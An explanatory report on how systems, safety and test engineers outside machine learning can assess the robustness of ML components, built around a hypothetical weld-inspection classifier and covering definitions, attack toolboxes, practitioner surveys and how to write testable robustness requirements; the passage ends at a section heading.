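# Robustness assessment of machine learning components by non-ML engineers

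## What is the robustness of a machine learning component, and who has to judge it?

A machine learning (ML) component is a part of a technical system whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It includes the trained model and the processing around it, such as the code that crops a camera image or turns a score into an alarm. Engineers build these components into cars, aircraft and factory equipment, often for tasks like recognising objects in images, where nobody knows how to write the rules by hand.

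An ML component is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, light fades, lenses get dirty, and people occasionally tamper with inputs. If a failure could injure people, someone has to judge before release whether the component is robust enough. Systems, safety, test and data engineers, who do not design or train models, do much of this work.

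In a hypothetical factory that makes welded parts, a camera photographs each weld on the production line, and a trained classifier labels each weld as sound or defective. Vibration from the line blurs some of the images.

Real factories have the same problem. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes an assessment method from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI. The programme tried the method on cases including welding inspection, but the results were not published because of confidentiality.

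### A definition that a test can settle

The official definitions of robustness are nearly the same, but they differ in the range of conditions they cover. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition: a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on ML, uses "under all foreseeable conditions", and an ISO report that Awadid and Robert cite includes any circumstances. The difference should matter to an engineer who has to sign for the result, because no finite set of tests can prove a claim about every possible circumstance.

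Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make robustness testable by adding a domain of changes, which specifies the kinds of change and their strength, and a tolerance, which is the lowest acceptable performance. A model is robust, relative to both, if no change in the domain pushes its performance below the tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions needs a much stricter one than a spam filter. A safety engineer learns almost nothing from a claim of robustness that doesn't specify both the domain and the tolerance. For the welds, the claim would include a range of blur and the largest permitted rise in missed defects.

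EASA uses "stability" for the effect of small input changes, such as sensor noise. A model f is stable if, whenever two inputs x and x′ differ by less than some amount δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ by less than some amount ε. EASA uses "robustness in adverse conditions" for harder cases: snow and fog, rare combinations at the edge of the operating conditions, data from a different source than the training data, and deliberate attacks. EASA would therefore probably treat mild blur from a shaking camera as a matter of stability, while Awadid and Robert treat it as robustness. Two engineers can disagree about whether a robustness test took place simply because they define the word differently.

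### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is the share of right answers on one set of test cases, and robustness is how little that share drops when the cases change. If the weld classifier is right on 99% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones, it is accurate on sharp images but not robust to blur. A classifier that is right on 60% of sharp images and 59% of blurred ones is robust to blur but too inaccurate to be useful.

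*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) states that a system must be accurate to be robust, but that an accurate system may still not be robust. Its example is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and then gets new data wrong. Ben Braiek and Khomh would class that as a failure of generalisation, meaning performance on new data from the same source as the training data. They treat generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Their version is more useful in practice because it implies that the team should first test the classifier on ordinary, sharp weld images it has not seen. If the classifier fails, the team can postpone the blur test.

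Reliability adds time and frequency. EASA takes its definition from an aerospace safety guideline: the probability that an item performs its function under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified period. A blur test gives no such probability. It gives performance at a certain blur, and to get from there to reliability an engineer also needs to know how often the line produces that blur. (Usage varies here too. One ISO quality standard files robustness under reliability.)

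Safety is a property of the whole system. A classifier that does badly on blurred images can be part of a safe production line if another device detects the blur and sends those welds to a human inspector. A classifier can also be perfectly robust to blur and still miss one rare, dangerous kind of crack every time. This is why Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae hold in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in safety-critical systems. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States also assess the complete system rather than the model in isolation.

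### Natural perturbations, attacks and shifts

A perturbation is a defined change to an input, with a stated severity. Natural perturbations imitate changes that happen without anyone's intent, and the standard example is blur from camera vibration. AIMOS, one of the Confiance.ai tools, can apply this blur to stored images, so the test takes little effort. The engineer makes a blurred copy of the original weld image and compares the component's outputs for the two images.

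An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody chooses in order to make the model fail. EASA gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing assistant warns the pilot of an object that is not there. Some attacks are invisible to people, such as faint noise that makes a model label a harmless mole as malignant. Others are visible, such as the specially printed T-shirt in Smith and colleagues' paper, which causes a person detector to miss the wearer. Because attackers search for changes that cause failure, a model can withstand a thousand random disturbances and still fail under attack. Good results on natural blur are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

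A shift in the data distribution changes the whole population of inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a traffic-sign model that is trained on images from a region where it rarely snows and then used in heavy snow. In the factory, a new lamp or a new steel supplier could cause a similar shift. The engineer has no original image to compare with each new one, and usually has to collect fresh data. Shifts can also be gradual. Kuwajima and colleagues, of the car-parts maker DENSO, point out that operational data tend to drift away from the test data after development ends, so a passed test becomes weaker evidence over time.

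The line between a shift and a perturbation is not sharp. For example, an engineer can treat snow as a perturbation by painting white patches over a picture of a traffic sign. Whether the test result holds for real snow depends on how well the patches imitate it.

Natural robustness covers every unintended change, sudden or gradual. Adversarial robustness covers the deliberate ones.

### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

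Engineers of safety-critical software write requirements for the system, derive requirements for each component, design the component and then write its code. Every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and every requirement has a test. Engineers usually draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to detailed design, with the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of single units, assembled components and the whole system. Each level of testing checks the software against the specification at the same height on the left.

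Training breaks the chain near the bottom. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, explain that the intended behaviour emerges from training, not from written "shall" statements, and that the result is a mass of numerical weights no reviewer can interpret. In ordinary inspection software, a reviewer could find the line that rejects a weld with a gap wider than half a millimetre and check it against the requirement, but a neural network has no such line.

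An ML component has no complete specification. Nobody can define, pixel by pixel, what a defective weld looks like, and if somebody could, the factory would have little need for ML. Examples take the place of the missing specification, and Mattioli and colleagues suggest that engineers could treat the data as the detailed requirements.

Kuwajima and colleagues go further and propose that engineers deliberately specify the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Usually, a team gathers one dataset and splits it, so the training and test sets resemble each other, but the team doesn't know how either relates to real operation. If the factory took all its photographs in a week when the line ran smoothly, neither set contains blurred images, and the classifier will pass with an excellent score.

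Code coverage also fails for neural networks. In ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have executed, because a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. In a neural network, every input runs through all the neurons to some degree, so Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. One photograph of a weld would be enough, but testers wouldn't learn from it how the network handles other photographs.

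A failed test is also harder to act on. According to Mattioli and colleagues, the cause may lie in the data, the training program or the underlying software framework. An engineer cannot tell which from one wrong answer about a weld.

EASA still leaves the validation of requirements, and the final verification of the component inside the complete system, to established methods. Those methods fall short for the steps in between, so the standard process needed a new part there.

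### From the V to the W

A second V is added for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. Engineers work down from the system requirements to requirements for the component and its data, and train a model. They then go up to a first evaluation, of the trained model. After that evaluation, they go down again to implement the model in software or hardware, and up a second time to verify the implemented version and integrate it into the system. Awadid and Robert describe the same shape for Confiance.ai, where engineers evaluate the model at the algorithm level before implementing it in software.

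EASA asks for checks of stability and robustness both after training and after implementation. Between the two checks, engineers freeze the weights, convert the model to another format, perhaps switch to simpler fixed-point arithmetic, and move it to the processor that will run it in service. Any of these steps can slightly change the outputs, so the model has to be checked again. A blurred image of a weld that scores just above the alarm threshold on the developers' workstation might score just below it on the factory's hardware. The first check is still useful because, if the model cannot handle blur, the team can go back to the data before anyone has spent money on implementing it.

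The W-shaped process is not yet a finished standard, at least in aviation, where the work on it is most detailed. EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment in June. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to public comments on its first AI rules, proposed in November 2025.

SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing an industry standard. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The first issue would apply only to supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and would exclude the two most critical levels of aircraft function.

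The US Federal Aviation Administration instead works through individual applications under existing rules, starting with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

### Who makes which decision

Job titles vary, and in a small firm one person may hold several of these roles. The decisions still need an owner.

| Role | Decision | On the weld line |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineer | In which operating conditions must the component work? | How much vibration must the inspection withstand? |
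| Safety engineer | Which errors are dangerous, and how much loss of performance is tolerable? | How much worse is a missed defect than a scrapped sound weld? |
| Data engineer | Do the data represent those conditions? | Do the test images include real blur, and did any of them leak into training? |
| ML engineer | Which model is ready for assessment, and what should change if it fails? | Would training on blurred images help? |
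| Test engineer | Does the evidence meet the requirement? | Does the classifier pass at the stated blur? |

Few of these people can decide alone. The systems engineer describes the vibration as millimetres of camera mount movement, the ML engineer describes the blur as a width in pixels, and somebody has to convert one into the other. EASA lists blur from camera vibration among the parameters that can define a component's operating conditions, and expects experts in the surrounding system and experts in the ML component to review those parameters and their ranges.

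There is also a case for keeping the final judgement away from the people who built the model. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* recommends separating those who build and use models from those who verify and validate them. Under EASA's similar definition of independence, the developer of an item should not be the only one to validate it. Neither requires the judge to be a non-ML engineer, since a second ML engineer would also be independent. Smith and colleagues want ML specialists on the assessment team, including specialists in attacks, with domain experts to help judge what a failure would mean for the application.

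Confiance.ai intended its method for systems and data engineers as well as ML engineers, but in the process Awadid and Robert describe, the ML engineer runs the perturbation test.

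## Do current tools really suit only machine learning specialists?

Awadid and Robert argue that existing ways to assess robustness are purely technical and suit only ML engineers, because they require substantial knowledge of ML. If they are right, many engineers responsible for a component's safety cannot check its robustness themselves. They offer the Confiance.ai method as an alternative.

Their evidence is a short review that cites eleven research papers on local robustness. A model is locally robust if its output stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of one given input, such as one photograph of a weld. Six of the papers cover formal verification, in which software tries to prove that the output stays acceptable for all of these inputs. The other five cover statistical verification, in which software estimates how likely one of these inputs is to produce an unacceptable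 output.

Awadid and Robert's claim is plausible, but they haven't shown that it is true. These methods are certainly hard for outsiders, but researchers write papers mainly for other researchers, so a difficult paper is weak evidence about the tools engineers can download. Awadid and Robert do not describe any study in which engineers tried to use a tool and failed. They also leave ordinary perturbation tests out of their review, such as comparing results on sharp and blurred images, even though they recommend that approach.

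### What an attack toolbox requires of its user

A better check is to list what an engineer has to know to use a typical toolbox, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that IBM contributed to the Linux Foundation. Confiance.ai built one of its components on ART. Suppose the test engineer at the weld factory wants to find the smallest change that makes the classifier label a defective weld as sound.

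The engineer first has to write a model wrapper, a short piece of Python that connects the trained model to the toolbox. This requires knowing the model's ML framework (often PyTorch or TensorFlow), the image size, and the range of pixel values. Mistakes don't always cause an error message. If the ML engineer trained the model on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the wrapper passes values from 0 to 255, the program may run normally and produce meaningless results.

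Many attacks also need a loss function, which turns the model's output and the right answer into a single number that is larger when the output is worse. An attack raises the loss, which is the opposite of what training does. To raise it quickly, the attack uses the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient lets the attack change all the pixels in a harmful direction at once instead of guessing, but computing it requires access to the inside of the model. If the factory bought its classifier without that access, the engineer has to realise that these attacks won't work and choose one that needs only the model's outputs.

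The engineer must then decide how to measure the size of a change. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of the research, describe three common measures, called distance norms. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger, as in this example of a greyscale image with 10,000 pixels:

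| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speck of dust darkens one pixel by 100 grey levels | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A weaker lamp darkens every pixel by 2 grey levels | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |

The lamp causes the larger change under L0 and L2, but the speck's change is 50 times larger under L∞. Choosing a norm therefore means deciding which physical changes count as small. The test engineer may be better able to decide this than the ML engineer, but only after someone has explained the norms. None of the three is a natural measure of blur, which changes pixels a lot near edges and hardly at all elsewhere.

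Finally, the engineer has to pick an attack. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) lists 74 attacks in ART and 82 in Counterfit, a Microsoft tool. The engineer also has to choose the attack's settings, such as the largest permitted distance, the step size and the number of steps. An attack that stops too early may find no failure, making the model look more robust than it is.

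Knowing the details of someone else's model and noticing when a result is wrong are probably bigger obstacles than the mathematics, since many engineers learned about gradients and distances at university. A blur test avoids most of these difficulties because it needs only images and the model's outputs. Whether a tool suits a non-ML engineer therefore depends heavily on the kind of test.

### What the open-source tools cover and how long they last

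Owotogbe and colleagues studied how well developers maintain open-source robustness tools. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, took 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, and used them to search GitHub for other Python projects. They looked at no more than ten results per search and inspected 334 candidates by hand. They kept 17, rejecting projects such as course assignments and code that only reproduced one paper's results. Most of the resulting 28 tools came from universities.

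Evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model, made up 89.1% of the attacks that the tools support. The tools support far fewer poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and far fewer attacks that copy a model. Most of the tools deal only with deliberate attacks, so an engineer worried about vibration could master most of them and still have no way to test for blur. Training the engineer would not solve this problem, which is different from the one Awadid and Robert describe.

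However, the search may exaggerate the focus on attacks. Its terms came from established toolboxes, most of them built for attacks, and AIMOS, the Confiance.ai tool that can blur images, is not among the 28.

Owotogbe and colleagues called a tool active if its developers had changed the main version of the code in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and one was archived, meaning its owner had made it read-only. One of the active tools is for Windows malware classifiers and another is for large language models, so the weld factory would have at most three active tools to choose from.

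They also estimated how long a tool stays active, counting from the first change to its code and allowing for the five tools that were still active. The median was 40.63 months, and about 30% of tools would still be active after five years. (One passage of the paper gives a median of 34.7 months instead. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, so the smaller figure probably runs to the last change and the larger one to the end of the 180 days without changes.)

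An inactive tool can still be usable, because it may be finished or its developers may be working on a version that the count misses. CleverHans, an attack library with more than 6,400 GitHub stars, is inactive by this rule. But ML frameworks change, and an inactive tool may stop working with current versions. An ML engineer can probably work around that, while a test engineer might not recognise the cause.

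The study is only indirect evidence about who can use these tools. Owotogbe and colleagues did not measure usability, for example by watching engineers use the tools or timing a first test, and they leave interviews with users to future work. They also left out commercial products and anything published outside GitHub. Because they searched only for Python projects, the study cannot show that robustness tools generally require Python.

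### What engineers have told researchers

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports the survey whose respondents come closest to non-ML engineers, though it is also the oldest survey. It questioned 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields in July and August 2017, as part of a Swedish car-industry project. Twenty worked on cars and 14 in aerospace. None considered themselves ML experts. Sixteen could build an ML solution, at least with guidance, 25 knew the basic concepts, and eight knew nothing about ML.

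Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents called robustness an extremely important challenge, and it stood out from the other challenges listed. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to verify ML in safety-critical systems. Respondents found simulated test cases the most promising solution, whereas the 64 research papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed more often proposed formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods.

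This gives Awadid and Robert some support, because researchers were concentrating on methods that these engineers found less promising. But the respondents rated broad ideas and did not try any tools. At most three of the 28 tools in the repository study existed at the time. Borg and colleagues also recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the respondents may have been more interested in ML than their coworkers were.

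Five years later, Tocchetti and colleagues collected papers published up to July 2022 and summarised 380 of them. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the gap between research and practice in ML robustness. Earlier studies of fairness had found that practitioners lacked guidance on which metrics and methods to choose. Tocchetti and colleagues expected studies of robustness to find the same, but they did not test this.

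They slightly overstated how little had been done, since interview studies about attacks already existed. For example, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their ML systems or protect against them.

A later interview study casts doubt on whether current tools suit even specialists. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who mostly worked as data scientists or data engineers. Almost none had tested their models against attacks before release, or even considered it, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. Most of the interviewees worked with ML for a living, so one might expect more of them to use the tools if the tools suited specialists well.

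Unsuitable tools are only part of the explanation. Mink and colleagues also found that companies rarely asked for such tests and had not made clear who was responsible for defending the model, problems that an easier tool would not fix.

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent survey of difficulties with robustness. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 85 people who consented, 33 finished, and the researchers counted 30 who had relevant experience. Participants could name more than one role. Seventeen were software engineers, 14 were data scientists and 13 were researchers, but only two worked in quality assurance and two in requirements engineering.

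When asked to choose their five main challenges in integrating ML models into software, 20 of the 30 respondents chose the lack of explanations for a model's outputs. Fourteen chose poor documentation of how the model works, and 14 chose poor documentation of its training and data. Nine chose not knowing how to test ML components. These answers suggest that a test engineer who has to write a model wrapper may not find the necessary details documented.

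However, Abdelkader and colleagues wanted feedback on ML-On-Rails, their own proposal for safeguards around a model in operation, rather than on tools for assessing robustness. The safeguards would check inputs, flag unfamiliar data or suspected attacks, and report problems with standard error codes. About 77% of participants agreed that ML-On-Rails was easy to understand and use, but they judged it from an illustrated example. The results also combine all the roles, so they don't show whether software engineers had more trouble than data scientists.

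Other recent studies are further from the question. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals about their awareness of attacks. *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) reports how 15 practitioners rated the importance of robustness and other qualities. None of these researchers tested Awadid and Robert's claim directly by giving a robustness tool to engineers outside ML and measuring whether they could get a correct result from it.

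### Coding, concepts and missing context

A tool can be unsuitable because an engineer cannot program it, understand its results, or connect those results to the system. The evidence for each of these reasons is different.

Attack toolboxes such as ART are Python libraries that depend on ML frameworks, so their users have to write code. Confiance.ai has not entirely removed this barrier. Its tool Chiru has a graphical interface for viewing results, but users have to add support for their type of model themselves, and two other components supply their noise functions as Python scripts.

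There is much less evidence about how many engineers can't use these tools because of the coding involved, and many test engineers already write Python. In Abdelkader and colleagues' survey, ten of the 30 participants complained that current software testing and debugging tools do not apply to ML components. This complaint is about ordinary software tools, so it doesn't show that anyone found a robustness toolbox too hard to program.

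Researchers have documented the conceptual barrier better. In the same survey, participants had the most trouble understanding and communicating the terms "model uncertainty", "out-of-distribution data" (data unlike the training data) and "online prediction". They had somewhat less trouble with "adversarial attacks". In workshops with the Swedish car industry, Borg and colleagues found that participants tended to reduce robustness to "something you can trust", which doesn't help engineers choose a tolerance. Learning more is also difficult, because Mink and colleagues' interviewees could find mostly research papers about attacks.

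People also confuse attacks on models with ordinary computer security. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 people mentioned a defence. All 13 named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption, but only eight interviews included a defence against attacks on the model itself.

But most of this evidence comes from people who work with ML, so it is little evidence of whether outsiders find the concepts harder. The best evidence on that question comes from two correlations in Borg and colleagues' survey. Respondents who knew more about ML gave more weight to the problems that nobody can see how a model reaches its answers (a correlation of 0.61) and that the number of possible inputs is enormous (0.54). Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find these two problems especially hard to grasp, but the non-experts may have understood them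 and worried more about other things.

Kakkad and colleagues found that experience in security was associated with concern about attacks, while experience in ML was not. But the study had only 12 participants, and the p-values were 0.035 and 0.056, a difference far too small to rely on.

Missing system context is a barrier that neither a simpler interface nor a course in ML would remove. A typical attack toolbox takes a model and some images, and reports how often the model fails. It has no input for how far the camera mount moves, and it doesn't estimate how many cracked welds would leave the factory. Borg and colleagues found the same omission in research. None of the solutions in the papers they reviewed addressed how to specify requirements or integrate ML with conventional components.

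That finding covers papers up to about 2017. There is little systematic evidence about how far today's tools take the surrounding system into account, but the problem remains. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) asked 128 practitioners what a robustness audit should include. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, they note that failures can come from interactions between parts of a system. This makes it hard to tell whether testing the model alone is enough. Even an ML engineer who runs the toolbox perfectly needs the systems engineer's knowledge of the production line to judge that.

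## How can a robustness requirement be written so that a test can settle it?

Engineers outside ML can do some of their most important work before testing begins, by writing down exactly what the component must withstand. Regulation gives them little help. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), it sets no metrics or thresholds.

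Suppose the weld factory requires only that the classifier be robust to blur. The ML engineer blurs the test images slightly, sees accuracy fall from 99% to 97%, and reports a pass. The safety engineer blurs them more, sees accuracy fall to 80%, and reports a failure. Neither has made a mistake, and no further test could settle the argument, because the requirement doesn't specify how much blur to apply or how far accuracy may fall.

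A test can settle this version:

> Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 2 pixels must not lower the weld classifier's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on images that the line camera takes within its stated operating conditions. The test must show this with 95% confidence.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation measures its width.

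| Part of the requirement | For the welds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The trained model and its image processing | Does the blur come before or after resizing? |
| Operating conditions | The factory's stated ranges of light, camera position and weld type | Which images belong in the test? |
| Perturbation and range | Gaussian blur, standard deviation from 0 to 2 pixels | How much change must the classifier withstand? |
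| Performance measure | Accuracy | What counts as doing well? |
| Largest permitted loss | 3 percentage points | When does the classifier fail? |
| Confidence | 95% | How sure must the team be that a pass was not luck? |

Awadid and Robert's test process can start only after someone has written a requirement that states the largest tolerable deviation at a given strength of perturbation. They don't explain how to choose either number.

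"Up to 2 pixels" means that the limit on the fall in accuracy applies at every level of blur in the range, not to the average. Suppose accuracy falls by 0, 0, 1 and 9 points at standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pixels. The average fall of 2.5 points looks like a pass, but the classifier does badly at 2 pixels.

If accuracy starts at 99%, a fall of 3 percentage points quadruples the share of wrong answers, from 1% to 4%. The limit covers only the fall, so the factory also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unblurred images.

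Requiring a confidence level means that the component fails unless the test gives strong evidence that it meets the limit. If a team measures a fall of 2.5 points on a few hundred images, the true fall could easily be above the 3-point limit. At 95% confidence, a classifier whose true fall exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Whether a measured fall is small enough to pass depends on the number of test images.

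### From a hazard to a number of pixels

The figure of 2 pixels should come from the production line. The hazard is that a car leaves the factory with a cracked weld, and the classifier contributes to it by labelling the weld as sound. One physical cause of this error is vibration, which moves the camera while the shutter is open and spreads light from one point on the weld across several pixels. The engineer can imitate this effect with a blur of a certain width.

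*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS, describes the same kind of translation for cars. The car is required to identify pedestrians. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the boxes it draws around them be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

Engineers can start from an existing list of physical causes instead of thinking of every one themselves. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 30 things that degrade car cameras, including ageing lenses, scratches, dirt and unstable power. For each one, experts ask whether it changes the brightness of pixels, their position, or both. The list also records which problems occur together, such as vibration and a misplaced camera.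 A factory that tests only for blur may therefore overlook images that are both blurred and shifted.

*Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) documentation, lists a perturbation and its settings for many operational risks. For example, it matches high-frequency vibration with jitter, which has one setting for each direction, and an out-of-focus target with defocus blur.

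The last step is to convert millimetres into pixels. In a real Renault weld inspection project, one of the Confiance.ai cases, a shift of 5 millimetres moves the weld by about 100 pixels (European Trustworthy AI Foundation, *Renault Welding inspection*), so one millimetre is about 20 pixels. If the camera's position varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres during an exposure, the movement smears each point of the weld with a standard deviation of about 2 pixels.

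This assumes that the camera shakes in all directions and many times per exposure. A single sideways movement would leave a streak, which motion blur would imitate better. It also assumes that all images are the same size, but a third of Renault's images have half the width and height of the others, and in those the same vibration would blur the weld by only 1 pixel.

The team can check the conversion against real photographs. Confiance AI's *Dataset Description* gives every Renault image a sharpness score and classes images below 950 as blurred. A data engineer could blur sharp photographs by 2 pixels and see whether their scores match those of photographs blurred on the line.

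Renault's published operating conditions are not precise enough for a test to settle. They limit the rotation of the weld to 10 degrees either way and its shift to 5 millimetres, but they set no limit on blur, whose level "can be variable". This is hardly more testable than "robust to blur". The rotation limit also differs between documents. Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, written for a public competition on the Renault data in 2025, tests rotation up to 30 degrees, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives 30 degrees as the acceptable limit for the weld case. An engineer who saw the classifier fail at 20 degrees could not tell from these documents whether it had broken a requirement.

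### Why missed defects need their own limit

A classifier could still meet the weld requirement while missing every defect in blurred images. Only 1.4% of the welds in Renault's dataset are defective. If the classifier finds every defect in sharp images, and blur doesn't affect how well it judges sound welds, its accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points.

The factory therefore needs a second limit that applies only to defective welds. For example, blur of up to 2 pixels must not increase the share of defective welds that the classifier labels as sound by more than 1 percentage point. AMLAS gives the general reason, which is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, though both count as one error.

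For the competition, Confiance AI set a cost of 3,000 for a missed defect and 30 for a false alarm, but the robustness score didn't use these costs. After a revision in June 2025, it used the F1 score, which counts a missed defect and a false alarm equally. It also combined the results at increasing levels of blur into a single number. The score could therefore be high even if missed defects rose at the strongest blur.

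European Trustworthy AI Foundation states that the classifier must never label a defective weld as sound, which is stricter than setting a limit. This is a reasonable aim, but no test can prove that the classifier meets it.

Renault's classifier can also answer "unknown", which sends the image to a human operator, so the requirement must specify how to count this answer. Counting it as an error would make a classifier look fragile for cautiously handing over blurred images, but if it is ignored, a classifier could get a perfect score by handing over every image. The competition compromises by assigning a cost of 20 to an "unknown" on a sound weld and 41 to one on a defective weld.

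### Where the thresholds come from

The most defensible limits are based on the harm the whole system can tolerate. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares the distance at which a car recognises a stop sign with the car's stopping distance of 25.55 metres. A car that first recognises the sign at 10 metres cannot stop in time, even if it does so with high confidence.

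Suppose 140 of the 10,000 welds the line makes each day are defective. If the factory's later checks can catch seven missed defects a day, the classifier can be allowed to miss up to 5% of defects. If it misses 4% in sharp images, blur can add at most 1 percentage point. This limit is stricter than necessary if blur affects only a few images, so the factory also needs to know how often blur occurs. The weak point of this method is the figure of seven, because somebody has to show that the later checks catch what the classifier misses.

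NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises engineers to set thresholds before testing, according to the consequences of failure. A 2% drop in detection accuracy may not matter when a system counts vehicles, but may matter a lot when it identifies threats. Starting from current performance is easier, and if the classifier loses 2.5 points today, a limit of 3 is certainly achievable. But that doesn't show that a 3-point loss is safe, and a team that sees the results first can always choose a limit that its model meets.

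Awadid and Robert's process allows this mistake. If a model narrowly fails, the engineer may reduce the perturbation until it passes. This shows how much blur the model can take, but it doesn't satisfy the original requirement. The human inspectors' current performance is a better starting point than the model's, because it at least shows what the factory would give up.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base their limits on human perception. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They showed about 2,000 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. Some images were originals, and the others had one of eight alterations.

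The same amount of alteration can affect images differently, as when brightening may help people see a dark photograph but makes objects in a bright one harder to see. Hu and colleagues therefore scored how much each alteration degraded the image to the human eye, from 0 for no visible loss of quality to 1 for loss of all visual information. They then estimated the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly and the score at which people stopped giving the same answer as for the original image.

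| Alteration | Limit for accuracy | Limit for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could tolerate a lot of blur, but these limits hold only for one collection of photographs. With smaller, coarser images, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. A weld factory would need to run its own experiment, preferably with trained inspectors, who look at a weld for longer than 200 milliseconds.

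Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers within the human limits. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, and the researchers attributed this to the models' training data. But the six models they tested on the larger photographs lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, so they would probably have met a 3-point limit like the one for the welds.

The requirement Hu and colleagues propose is hard to pass largely because it permits no loss of accuracy. A model passes only if its measured loss plus a margin for chance is zero or less, so a model whose accuracy did not change would pass only about one time in 20. A usable requirement needs to permit some loss, even when people's accuracy does not drop.

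In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 alterations and 16 object categories. No network matched human accuracy over the full range from the original image to complete distortion, and the gap was largest for blur. This supports using human performance as a standard, since a network that fell short of it could make mistakes that a human inspector would not.

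The same study also contains the best evidence against using human limits, because it shows that people and networks fail differently. People coped about equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, which look alike, but networks did better with uniform noise when the distortion was severe. The three best networks beat people on images with very strong Gaussian noise. A human limit can therefore be stricter than necessary, and people may not notice a difference that affects the network. Engineers can reuse one human limit for alterations that look alike, but they have to test the network on each.

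For the competition, Confiance AI applied the human standard informally, increasing the blur until the weld was no longer visible. Judging by eye works poorly for borderline images because people disagree about them. When a participant asked whether a dark image was within the operating conditions, Confiance AI called it ambiguous.

For the weld line, it is probably best to take the range of blur from measured vibration and the permitted losses from the safety budget. Human perception is then a useful check on the range. If trained inspectors cannot see a crack through 2 pixels of blur, the factory should consider fixing the camera mount before demanding more from the classifier.

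### What the test data must contain

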